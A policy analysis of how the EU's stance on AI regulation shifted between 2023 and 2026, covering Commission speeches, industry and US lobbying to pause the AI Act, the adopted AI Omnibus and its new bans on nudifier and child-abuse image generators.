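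But the European Commission's *A Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (2025) does not call for abolishing digital rules, and its first page counts "a stable and predictable legal environment" among Europe's assets. The Commission also expects enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the largest online platforms, to help new companies by opening up closed systems, according to its *Annexes to COM(2025)30* (2025). In the Compass, then, a strict rule can count as good for growth if it restrains a dominant company and gives smaller rivals room. The Commission could have defended limits on frontier AI developers in the same way, since most of these companies are large and foreign.

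### The Paris summit and InvestAI

Less than two weeks later, von der Leyen spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025), she said that developers had released three generations of ever more powerful models in little over a year, and that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within another year.

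The prospect of reasoning machines, which she had discussed at Bletchley, now seemed much nearer. At Bletchley it had led her to talk about safety, but in Paris it led her to "Europe's specific place in the global race for AI". She said the earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and this one was about action.

Von der Leyen's main action was InvestAI, a programme to mobilise €200 billion. A group of companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion, and she said the EU could add €50 billion. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the total includes a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are meant for the "open, collaborative development of the most complex AI models". She compared the gigafactories to CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva where researchers from many countries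 share equipment that no university could afford alone.

Von der Leyen said that global leadership in AI was "still up for grabs", which, along with the gigafactories, suggests an ambition to reach the frontier. She also said, much as Draghi had, that Europe should focus on bringing AI into industry. These aims are in tension, and the first is harder to reconcile with a cap on training.

She defended the AI Act as "one single set of safety rules" in place of 27 national ones, and said that safety was in the interest of business. She then promised to cut red tape, but did not say which parts of the Act she considered red tape. Nothing in the speech suggests that she meant the duties for the most capable models.

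She also named open source as a feature of European AI. Developers of open models let anyone download, run and modify them, and cannot recall the copies. An EU that builds its industry on open models would find it awkward to support an international rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw dangerous ones. Von der Leyen did not discuss this tension. She proposed international cooperation to spread the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries, and did not call for limits.

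The setting partly explains this. France had chosen action as the theme, and she was addressing entrepreneurs and investors as well as heads of government. But this was the third in a series of summits that governments had begun to discuss AI safety, so leaving out international limits is more significant here than in Draghi's report on the economy.

### The AI Continent Action Plan

On 9 April 2025 the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) set out how Europe would become an "AI continent", a phrase von der Leyen had used in Paris. Its first sentence describes the EU as "committed and determined to become a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". The plan has five pillars, which the law firm Clifford Chance's *EU AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) lists as computing power, data, innovation and adoption, skills, and regulatory simplification. The computing pillar relies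 on the money announced in Paris, including InvestAI and the funding for gigafactories.

The simplification pillar simplifies less than its name suggests. The Commission promised an AI Act Service Desk, a central office to answer companies' questions and help them comply. In its announcement, reprinted as *Commission sets course for Europe's AI leadership* (2025), the Commission credited the AI Act with raising citizens' trust and giving investors "the legal certainty they need to scale up and deploy AI". Given that description, it probably did not see the Act simply as a burden.

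There were signs of a less settled view. The Commission also opened a consultation on how to make compliance easier, and the news service MLex noted in *Action plan to make Europe an ‘AI continent’ published by EU Commission* (2025) that the answers might inform amendments to the AI Act. The European Policy Centre, a think tank, judged the Commission's commitment to enforcement uncertain in *A first look at the EU’s AI Continent Action Plan*, because parts of the Act would not apply for another two years.

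In its plan, the Commission praised the AI Act's legal certainty, but seven months later it proposed to postpone the Act's high-risk duties. The plan was therefore a poor guide to what the Commission would do, even on a subject it covered directly.

The Commission's plan was its main statement on AI that spring, and it had no separate pillar for frontier risk or global limits. Clifford Chance's chart of the plan lists international engagement under "Other", next to cooperation among stakeholders. The international engagement item refers to a forthcoming strategy on digital sovereignty, security and democracy.

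### The speech of September 2025

In *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered to Parliament on 10 September 2025, von der Leyen (2025) said, "A European AI is essential for our future independence". She said gigafactories would help start-ups train their next models, and cited a declaration by European technology companies pledging to invest in the continent's "tech sovereignty". She also said that the omnibuses proposed so far would save companies €8 billion a year and that a digital omnibus was on its way.

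Draghi had been willing to depend on American models as long as trade kept them available, whereas von der Leyen now wanted European ones. CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026) links the shift to Donald Trump's re-election and to concern about Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It warns that poorly targeted support for European alternatives to American services could take money away from areas where Europe might innovate.

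Von der Leyen mentioned neither the AI Act nor frontier risk, and she proposed no international limits on AI. She could have presented the code of practice and the duties for general-purpose models, both new that summer, as progress on the danger she had described in 2023.

She was willing to propose limits and to lead abroad on other issues, but said nothing about doing either for AI. She said Europe should "step up where others have stepped away" and announced an EU-led initiative on global health. She wanted to promote carbon pricing abroad so that European industry would face fairer competition. For social media, she suggested it was time to consider an age limit like those for smoking and drinking, and promised a panel of experts to advise her.

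Von der Leyen was defiant about digital regulation in general. Defending a trade deal with the United States that many in Europe had criticised, she insisted, "We set our own standards." In 2023 she had described the AI Act as a blueprint for the world. Two years later, responding to pressure from Washington, she made the smaller claim that Europe had a right to rules at all.

### How much changed, and why

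In both 2023 and 2025, von der Leyen gave a State of the Union speech to the European Parliament and a speech at that year's summit in the same AI series. She gave AI safety a central place in both 2023 speeches and little or none in the 2025 ones. A change of speaker or type of document therefore cannot explain the drop in attention.

It is harder to say why extinction risk dropped out of von der Leyen's speeches. In 2023 Parliament and the governments were still negotiating the AI Act, so she had a reason to stress the dangers that justified it. The extinction warning was also fresh news. By September 2025 the Act was law, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza took up much of her speech. The competitiveness turn may have contributed, but growth was a priority throughout, and she still raised extinction risk alongside competitiveness in 2023 and returned to the subject in 2026, when she called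 for pacing.

The texts fit some of the predictions better than others:

- **Fear of falling behind.** Draghi's complaint about the computing threshold fits the prediction that officials would treat AI limits as burdens. Von der Leyen's defence of the Act in Paris and the Commission's praise for it in April do not.
- **Lost credibility.** The move from a "blueprint for the whole world" to "our own standards" is what this argument predicts, though US pressure would explain it equally well.
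- **Hope for European frontier developers.** This fits the texts of 2025 best. The gigafactories, the aim of global leadership and the language of independence all assume that Europe should build advanced models itself.
- **Little to lose.** Draghi comes closest, because he accepts that others will build the most advanced models. But he wants access to those models, and does not suggest that Europe could therefore afford to limit them.
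- **Common rule removes the disadvantage.** Von der Leyen used this reasoning for carbon prices in 2025 but not for AI.
- **Separate questions.** The 2023 speech fits, with growth and frontier risk side by side. The texts of 2024 and 2025 do not have enough on frontier risk to test the idea.

These texts are a reasonable guide to the Commission's priorities because they show what it wanted its audience to notice. But none of them addresses whether it would have signed a binding agreement if the United States and China had offered one. A commissioner could have left frontier risk out of every speech and still have told officials to accept such an agreement.

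## Campaigns by companies and by Washington to pause the AI Act

While the Commission was drafting its speeches and plans, companies, campaigners and the US government lobbied it over the AI Act. Many of their demands were public, so they can be compared with what the EU later enacted. The comparison shows fairly clearly which limits companies objected to, but it is much weaker evidence of who caused the delay.

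### The chief executives' letter

Campaigning began within two weeks of the Draghi report, when Meta coordinated an open letter under the name "EU needs AI", according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, found that at least a third of the letter's supposedly independent European supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or partnered closely with it.

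Calls to "stop the clock" on the AI Act by postponing duties that did not yet apply became prominent in June 2025. Poland suggested the delay at the start of the month while chairing the Council of the EU. The Commission then said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply weren't ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

On 3 July the chief executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). They wanted it to cover the rules for high-risk systems, due to apply in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due to apply in less than a month. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the American investment firm General Catalyst, published the letter.

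The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* put the number of signatories at 46, and the initiative's website later listed 58. They include the heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas, the jigsaw puzzle maker Ravensburger and the sugar producer Südzucker. Most of these companies use AI but do not train large models. Mistral does, so the Act's duties for model providers would apply to it directly. The head of ASML also signed, and by September 2025 ASML had invested in Mistral, which gave it a stake in European model development as well as in the chip trade.

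The signatories cited the "competitiveness and sovereignty challenges" that Draghi had identified, although the main chapters of his report did not call for delaying the Act. They also complained that standards and guidelines were unfinished, which was true for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, they objected that the code of practice had not yet appeared. The Commission published it a week later, which largely answered that objection.

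### The Commission's refusal

The Commission rejected the idea the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists in the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He was responding to several member states as well as companies, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025).

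Regnier explained that Parliament and the governments had set the deadlines and the Commission's job was to enforce them. The Commission therefore could not suspend the Act on its own, but it could propose that lawmakers change the dates. In the same answer, Regnier said that a simplification omnibus was coming later in the year and that the Commission took industry's concerns "extremely seriously".

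A journalist then asked about an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had apparently said that a decision on pausing the AI Act would depend on the state of the standards. By the journalist's account, she had also said that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. Regnier declined to contradict her and said the standards would be ready "when they will be ready".

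On 22 September another Commission official, Yvo Volman, told members of Parliament there would be no "overall moratorium" on the Act, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). That wording allowed for a partial delay, which the Commission proposed two months later for high-risk systems only. The proposal reversed its position on those systems' dates, since Regnier had listed August 2026 among the legal deadlines, but the Commission never accepted the chief executives' demand for a pause covering the most capable models.

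### Draghi's narrower request

Draghi asked for less than the chief executives did. In a speech on 16 September 2025, he called the AI Act a "source of uncertainty" but said the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He thought the codes of practice that most major developers had signed, together with the Commission's guidelines, had clarified responsibilities. He said only the high-risk stage should be paused until its drawbacks were better understood, and he gave no end date.

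A year earlier, he had used the Act's computing threshold for the most capable models as his example of excessive precaution. He did not object to it in the speech.

Draghi suggested that authorities enforce the rules through "ex post assessment", looking at what a model can do in practice and which dangers it has already shown. Authorities working this way would mostly act after a product is in use. That may be tolerable for hiring software, where a rejected applicant can complain and the company can correct the program. It is a poor way to control a model whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe, which is why the Act asks developers of such models to test them before release. If Draghi wanted to replace that testing, he was proposing a deeper change to the frontier rules than a two-year pause. But he may have meant only that authorities should look at what a model can do rather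 than how much computing power went into it.

### The letters against a pause

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine academics and other individuals asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act. The signatories of EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and The Future Society, which works on AI governance. They doubted that the changes would stay small. In their view, the first omnibus, on companies' sustainability duties, had gone far beyond minor changes, and the European Ombudsman was investigating how the Commission had prepared it. The signatories wanted a full impact assessment and a public consultation for any new proposal.

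Their main concern was fundamental rights. A letter sent to von der Leyen two weeks earlier dealt much more directly with frontier risk. Its signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist, as well as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They warned that leading developers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing" when releasing models, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. The letter concerned the rules for general-purpose models, and the following week the chief executives asked for those rules to be postponed.

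Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reported that 31 groups asked the Commission in September to keep to the schedule. Many governments had missed the deadline for naming a national regulator. The groups also pointed to a Hungarian law allowing facial recognition at Pride events, which legal experts thought the Act prohibited. On this evidence, the Act's bans, in force since February, had little effect on Hungary's government.

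In an April 2026 letter, the privacy organisation EPIC, Public Citizen and other US groups also asked the EU to stand by its laws (EPIC, 2026). They warned that simplifying the laws at that moment "emboldens the U.S. administration and tech industry" to keep pushing for deregulation.

### Money and meetings

The companies had far more access than their opponents. The best-known figures come from the EU's Transparency Register, where organisations declare their own lobbying budgets and the Commission and Parliament record meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the digital industry's entries and put its lobbying spending at €151 million a year, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). The total covers 733 registered groups (TechCentral.ie, 2025). Meta spent the most, at €10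 million.

The two groups counted 146 meetings between large technology companies and the Commission in the first half of 2025, and 232 with members of the European Parliament, or roughly three per working day in total (Marinescu, 2025, *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*). AI was the most common topic, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

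The Commission also held five "reality check" workshops while preparing the digital omnibus. LobbyControl counted 138 attendees, of whom 114 represented companies and nine civil society.

These figures show lobbying effort and access, but they are rough. LobbyControl found at least 16 implausible budgets among the 189 organisations that declared €1 million or more, and suspects that some large groups under-report. Its 2026 total for the technology sector is only €73 million because it excludes organisations that declared less than €1 million. The budgets also cover all EU lobbying, including on online platforms and privacy, so the amount spent on delaying the AI Act is unknown.

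### The January 2026 study

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl looked for evidence that lobbyists' access had given them influence. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the text of the Commission's digital omnibus proposals with papers that companies and trade associations had sent to the Commission and national governments. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight changes the two groups examined closely match industry positions.

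The study quotes three submissions on the delay. DigitalEurope, a trade association, wanted the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after the relevant standards appeared. CCIA, which represents large technology companies, wanted the same interval for the whole Act. Meta wanted to pause implementation and enforcement altogether so that lawmakers could make "meaningful reforms". The study treats the Commission's proposal as proof that a year-long campaign by the industry and the Trump administration had succeeded.

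The most telling match between industry requests and the Commission's proposals concerns public registration. Under the original Act, a company that decides its system is not high-risk despite its use in a sensitive field must register it in a public database. DigitalEurope and another association, Dot Europe, asked the Commission to remove this duty, and the Commission proposed to delete it. The delay in technical standards cannot explain this proposal, because registering a system requires no such standard.

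DigitalEurope (2026) rejected the study's account. It said that large technology companies were a small part of its membership, that each member had one vote and that its work on the AI Omnibus mostly concerned industries such as machinery and health technology. This is a fair objection to calling its positions "Big Tech's", but it does not rebut the claim that industry influenced the text, since machinery makers are industry too. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond when the Business and Human Rights Centre invited them to.

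### Whether missing standards forced the delay

The main alternative to the lobbying explanation is that the EU could not have applied the high-risk rules on time because the technical standards were late. *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a letter from DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, states that only 15 of the 45 required standards had appeared and that nearly half were unlikely to be ready by August 2026. Only eight of the 27 member states had named the authorities that would supervise companies. Without clear standards, a large company can pay lawyers to estimate what the rules require, but a small one might have to stop selling. The association wanted the high-risk duties delayed until at least August 2027, but did not ask to delay the duties for general-purpose models.

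This explanation fits what the EU delayed well, since the model rules did not depend on the missing standards. It also fits the position Virkkunen reportedly took in July, before most of the submissions in the January study existed.

The signatories of the July 2025 counter-letter held industry mainly responsible for the late standards, since companies dominate the committees that write them. If so, the missing standards were partly the industry's own doing and not a cause independent of it. The letter does not show that companies stalled on purpose, though. Writing 45 standards for a new technology in two years was always going to be difficult, and small firms had little to gain from not having them.

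The Commission could also have responded to the late standards by keeping the dates and issuing temporary guidance, or by telling national authorities to be lenient with companies that made an honest attempt to comply. Lobbying may have affected which option it chose, even if lobbying did not make the standards late.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government campaigned over the same months. Vance had already criticised EU regulation in February 2025. In August, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to work against the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025) reports that Donald Trump then threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws targeted American technology companies. The Commission answered that regulating economic activity on its own territory was the EU's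 "sovereign right".

This pressure is hard to separate from company lobbying. According to LobbyControl, the senior Meta lobbyist Joel Kaplan said in February 2025 that the company would seek Trump's help whenever it felt EU rules discriminated against it. A week later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged US senators to push back against those rules.

The EU was also in a weak position to resist. Draghi said in his speech that reliance on the United States for defence was one reason given for accepting the 2025 trade deal "largely on American terms". He did not say that the deal affected the AI Act.

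The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which European manufacturers and small firms had also complained about, but kept the dates for general-purpose models. This suggests that American pressure was not the main cause of the delay, since most of the companies burdened by the model rules are American. The EU may have kept those dates partly because the model duties had already begun. The European Commission noted in its reasons for the Omnibus that these duties and the bans were "already applicable". By November it was too late to postpone their start, although lawmakers could still have suspended the duties.

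Washington may have had more effect on enforcement. LobbyControl reports that von der Leyen intervened in March 2026 to postpone a €1 billion fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, reportedly to avoid US retaliation. That case concerned competition, but fear of retaliation could also make the Commission hesitate to fine an American AI developer.

### Demands and outcomes

The table compares the main demands with the AI Omnibus that lawmakers adopted. One entry comes from *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a lobby paper from the 2026 negotiations that appears in the German parliament's register.

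| Who | Demand | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives, July 2025 | Two-year pause for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems, none for models |
| Counter-letter, July 2025 | No delay and no reopening of the Act | High-risk duties delayed and Act reopened |
| Draghi, September 2025 | Open-ended pause for high-risk systems | Delay to set dates |
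| DigitalEurope, autumn 2025 | High-risk duties at least 12 months after standards appear | Delay to set dates |
| Meta, autumn 2025 | Pause for the whole Act | Delay for high-risk systems only |
| DIGITAL SME, undated | High-risk duties in August 2027 at the earliest | Both new dates are later than that |
| Lobby paper, 2026 | Pause for the whole Act, models included, to at least August 2028 | Only high-risk systems in products wait that long |
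| US government, 2025 | Removal of digital rules it considers discriminatory | Model duties, which mostly affect US developers, keep their dates |

Requests to pause only the rules for high-risk systems came closest to succeeding. Nobody got a pause for the frontier rules, so companies either had too little influence to obtain one or used their influence elsewhere, possibly on the content of the code of practice.

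A match between a demand and a law does not prove influence, because both may respond to the same problem. DIGITAL SME's request would resemble the Omnibus even if no official had read it. The order of events can also mislead. DigitalEurope requested a 12-month interval after the Commission opened its consultation in September 2025, but Virkkunen had reportedly favoured a year's grace in July. The association may have persuaded her privately before then, or it may have asked for something it knew she would accept.

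In another example, the 2026 lobby paper supported Parliament's wording for the new ban on sexual images made without consent, including a sentence saying the ban would not prevent companies from developing the underlying capabilities. The recitals of the adopted law contain a similar statement. But Parliament had already drafted the sentence quoted in the paper, so the match alone does not show who persuaded whom.

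The January study's count also doesn't measure influence. It found that seven of eight changes resemble lobby positions, which shows only how often a change had a lobbyist in favour of it. Measuring influence would require counting how many of the lobbyists' demands succeeded and how many failed, as Meta's demand to pause the whole Act did. With hundreds of registered groups asking for lighter rules, almost any simplification will match at least one group's position. A draft that changed after a particular meeting, or internal messages explaining the change, would be better evidence.

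### International limits

In the demands listed in the table, no company asked the EU to oppose international prohibitions on frontier AI, and neither did Draghi in his speech. The chief executives asked for changes to EU law and said that AI must be subject to "simplified and practical regulation". Meta's later demands, in a paper for Ireland's Council presidency, were sweeping but concerned the EU's own digital rules. Washington's public complaints were also about EU rules that applied to American companies.

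The sentence about developing capabilities in the 2026 lobby paper comes closest to an argument against a red line. The paper accepts a ban on a harmful use but calls for the law to leave capabilities alone. A company that held this view consistently would oppose a treaty forbidding certain capabilities, but the paper applies it only to image generators.

Nobody lobbied against international prohibitions, but this is weak evidence that companies would accept them. Lobbyists mostly react to proposals, and in 2025 the EU had not proposed any red line for frontier AI. The organisations behind the July counter-letter did not ask for one either, and were trying to save the existing law.

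## What the simplification law changed in the AI Act

The AI Omnibus became law eight months after the European Commission proposed it, and in several places the final text is stricter than the proposal. Parliament and member state governments kept two duties on companies that the Commission had wanted to remove, shortened a grace period and added two prohibited practices. They also took industrial machinery out of most of the AI Act, which the Commission had not proposed.

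### From proposal to law

SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) reports that the proposal of 19 November 2025 would have started the high-risk duties once standards and other compliance tools were ready, delaying them by at most 16 months. The Commission prepared no impact assessment, the study of options and effects that usually accompanies a major EU proposal. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) calls the amendments "technical in nature" and argues that no policy options were worth comparing. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. Even if that is a yearly figure, it is less than 3 per cent of the €17 billion a year that von der Leyen attributes to the twelve omnibuses together.

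Several governments disliked the flexible start date, which would have let the Commission trigger the duties early by finding that the tools were ready. They thought this would leave companies unsure of their legal position, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*. The Commission also wanted to let companies process sensitive personal data, such as health records, to find bias in any AI system, but at that stage only Sweden supported this without reservation. Cyprus, which chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2026, had already drafted a compromise that scaled back the Commission's plans, as Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act* reported.

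Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position replaced the flexible date with fixed ones and added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which produce fake nude images of real people. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed over the Act's list of product-safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Two parliamentary committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026)).

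### Who opposed it

On 16 June the full Parliament passed the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the breakdown by political group.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
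| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Members without a group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The Left was the only group in which most members voted against. The three groups to the right of the European People's Party accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions, while three-quarters of the Greens who voted were in favour. On a plain deregulation bill, the right would normally vote in favour and the Greens against.

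The totals don't show why members voted as they did, though. By June, rejecting the text would have meant that the high-risk duties started on 2 August without most of their standards, and some members may have voted for the package mainly to prevent that. Support had also narrowed since March, when only 23 members abstained. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that the Patriots refused to back the final compromise and that most French members of Renew and the Socialists abstained. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained and only seven voted in favour.

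EU governments adopted the law on 29 June. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026) list no votes against it and no abstentions, although they list both for other laws adopted that day. Belgium and Greece supported the text but regretted that it gave older AI generators extra time to mark their output as artificial.

### The changes, sorted

| Rule | Final text | Compared with the original Act |
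| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | Start 16 months later | Delayed |
| High-risk duties, systems in products | Start 12 months later | Delayed |
| Marking of artificial output | Four more months for generators already on sale | Delayed |
| National test environments for new systems | Governments have until 2 August 2027 to set them up | Delayed |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level | Loosened |
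| Public register of systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk | Entry still compulsory, with fewer details | Loosened |
| Machinery | Leaves most of the Act; similar requirements to follow under machinery law | Loosened |
| Other regulated products, such as toys and lifts | Commission can limit duties where product law protects people equally well | Loosened |
| Companies just above the small-business threshold | Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines | Loosened |
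| Sensitive data for detecting bias | More companies may use it, where strictly necessary | Loosened |
| Definition of a safety component | Leaves out systems used only for convenience or efficiency | Clarified |
| High-risk systems already on sale | Exemption covers later units of the same design | Clarified |
| Core requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | Same substance | Kept |
| The eight existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models | Same substance and dates | Kept |
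| Prohibited practices | Two more | Tightened |
| AI Office | Sole supervisor of more systems, with detailed powers | Tightened |

The two clarifications matter more than the label suggests. An AI component of a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a safety component. Lawmakers specified that a system used only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk rules, while software that controls the brakes would not. The change clarifies a vague definition, but it probably also reduces the number of systems the rules cover.

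The exemption for systems already on sale can make the delay longer than the official 16 months. The original Act exempted any high-risk system that was on the market before the requirements began, until its maker changed the design significantly. Under the Omnibus, one unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt every later unit of the same design. A hiring program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for years. Software changes often, which should limit the effect. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age.

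Lawmakers overruled the Commission on the public register, keeping the duty that DigitalEurope and Dot Europe had asked the Commission to remove. The Commission had also wanted to replace companies' duty to train staff with a duty on itself and national governments to promote AI skills, but the final law leaves a weaker duty on companies.

By contrast, AI in machinery, such as software that stops a factory robot's arm when a worker comes near, will now come under the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add safety requirements to that law that reflect those of the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for other products. Workers should lose little protection if the Commission does this on time and in full, but it has yet to write the rules.

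The AI Office now has sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those inside very large online platforms and search engines. A chatbot that a travel agency builds on another company's model, for example, comes under a national authority instead. National authorities also keep charge of some fields, such as policing, border control and banking. The Office can inspect and seal business premises, demand access to a system, order it off the market and fine its maker.

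The Commission presented this change as simplification, because one office would replace many national ones. The change can also make enforcement stricter if the Office has enough staff. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other posts. Lawmakers wrote that the Office must have "adequate resources", but left its funding to the ordinary budget procedure.

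### Testing the reason for the delay

Lawmakers wrote in the recitals that delays in standards, guidance and setting up national authorities threatened the high-risk duties and could raise costs so much that the original date no longer made sense.

The shortages were real. Besides the counts by DIGITAL SME, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service, described delays in naming national authorities and publishing standards. But the governments were responsible for naming the authorities, and the Commission was responsible for much of the guidance. The Commission can also adopt common specifications, technical rules that stand in for missing standards, and the recitals say these were late too. So the governments that voted for more time and the Commission that proposed it had caused part of the problem. Companies still could not be expected to meet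 requirements that nobody had spelled out.

The final delay also suits the problem of missing tools less well than the Commission's proposal did. The proposal made the start of the rules depend on those tools, whereas the final law sets a date whether they exist or not. If all the standards appear in early 2027, the hiring rules still won't apply until December. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same dilemma in 2027. Lawmakers accepted this in return for certainty, and a fixed date at least prevents the Commission from changing the timetable by itself.

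To avoid another delay, lawmakers set deadlines for the Commission's work. For example, it must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the high-risk requirements fit with other product laws. The Commission said it was "deeply concerned" by this deadline, since the rules for products don't apply until a year later. Yet companies need that year to prepare, and the lack of guidance was one reason for postponing the rules.

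Lawmakers let the new ban on sexual images start without final guidance. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, when the Commission had only just opened a consultation on draft guidelines, which runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A ban is easier to follow than requirements on data quality and risk management, which need more technical detail. But this ban obliges makers of image generators to judge which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", and they face large fines if they judge wrongly. Lawmakers evidently tolerated some uncertainty when they thought a harm was urgent.

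The missing standards are a good reason for some delay to the high-risk rules, but they don't adequately explain its full length or the looser duties around it. The duty to train staff, for example, had applied since February 2025 and depended on no standard. Lawmakers weakened it because it burdened smaller companies.

### The new bans

The Commission's proposal contained no new prohibited practices. A ban on AI "nudifier" apps gained support after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helped steer the law through Parliament as a rapporteur, led the push for the ban (Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*). Belgium then told the other governments that its agreement to the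 whole package was "contingent on this measure".

Article 5 now lists ten prohibited practices, two of them new. The first new ban covers AI systems that produce lifelike nude or sexual images, video or audio of a recognisable person who has not explicitly consented. The second covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The second ban has exceptions for lawful work such as criminal investigations and tests of whether a system will produce such material.

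The bans bind companies that put AI systems on the EU market and organisations or professionals that use them. Private individuals mostly fall under criminal law instead. How the bans treat a company depends on its product:

- An app that its maker designs to undress people in photos without their consent is illegal to sell.
- A general image generator is also illegal to sell if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce such images without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable safeguards.
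- A generator with good safeguards is legal even if someone occasionally gets around them. A business that does so on purpose breaks the law itself.

Possible safeguards include removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Lawmakers expect these safeguards to match the state of the art and account for known ways of bypassing them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

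The ban on general image generators without safeguards is also relevant to frontier AI, because it forbids a company from releasing a system that can predictably cause a specified harm unless effective safeguards are in place. The duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk contain no such explicit bar on release. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for systems that help users build biological weapons, for instance. They have not done so, but they have accepted the principle that a dangerous output can make a whole product unlawful.

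These bans are good evidence that EU lawmakers were still willing to prohibit uses of AI during the competitiveness turn, but weaker evidence that they would accept an expensive prohibition. Banning nudifiers costs European industry little, the tools' victims are easy to identify, and hardly anyone defends them in public.

### Repair or deregulation

On the first reading, the Omnibus repaired a law whose timetable had failed. The law firm Kennedys argued in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposed delay changed the timing of the high-risk requirements but not their content. Under the final law, this is still broadly true of stand-alone systems but not of machinery. It may not be true of other products either, because the Commission can now limit specific requirements for them. *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*, from the Swiss data-law site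 datenrecht.ch, judged that, apart from the postponement, the law offered less relief than expected. Parliament's refusal to delete the register, the shorter grace period for marking and the two bans support this reading.

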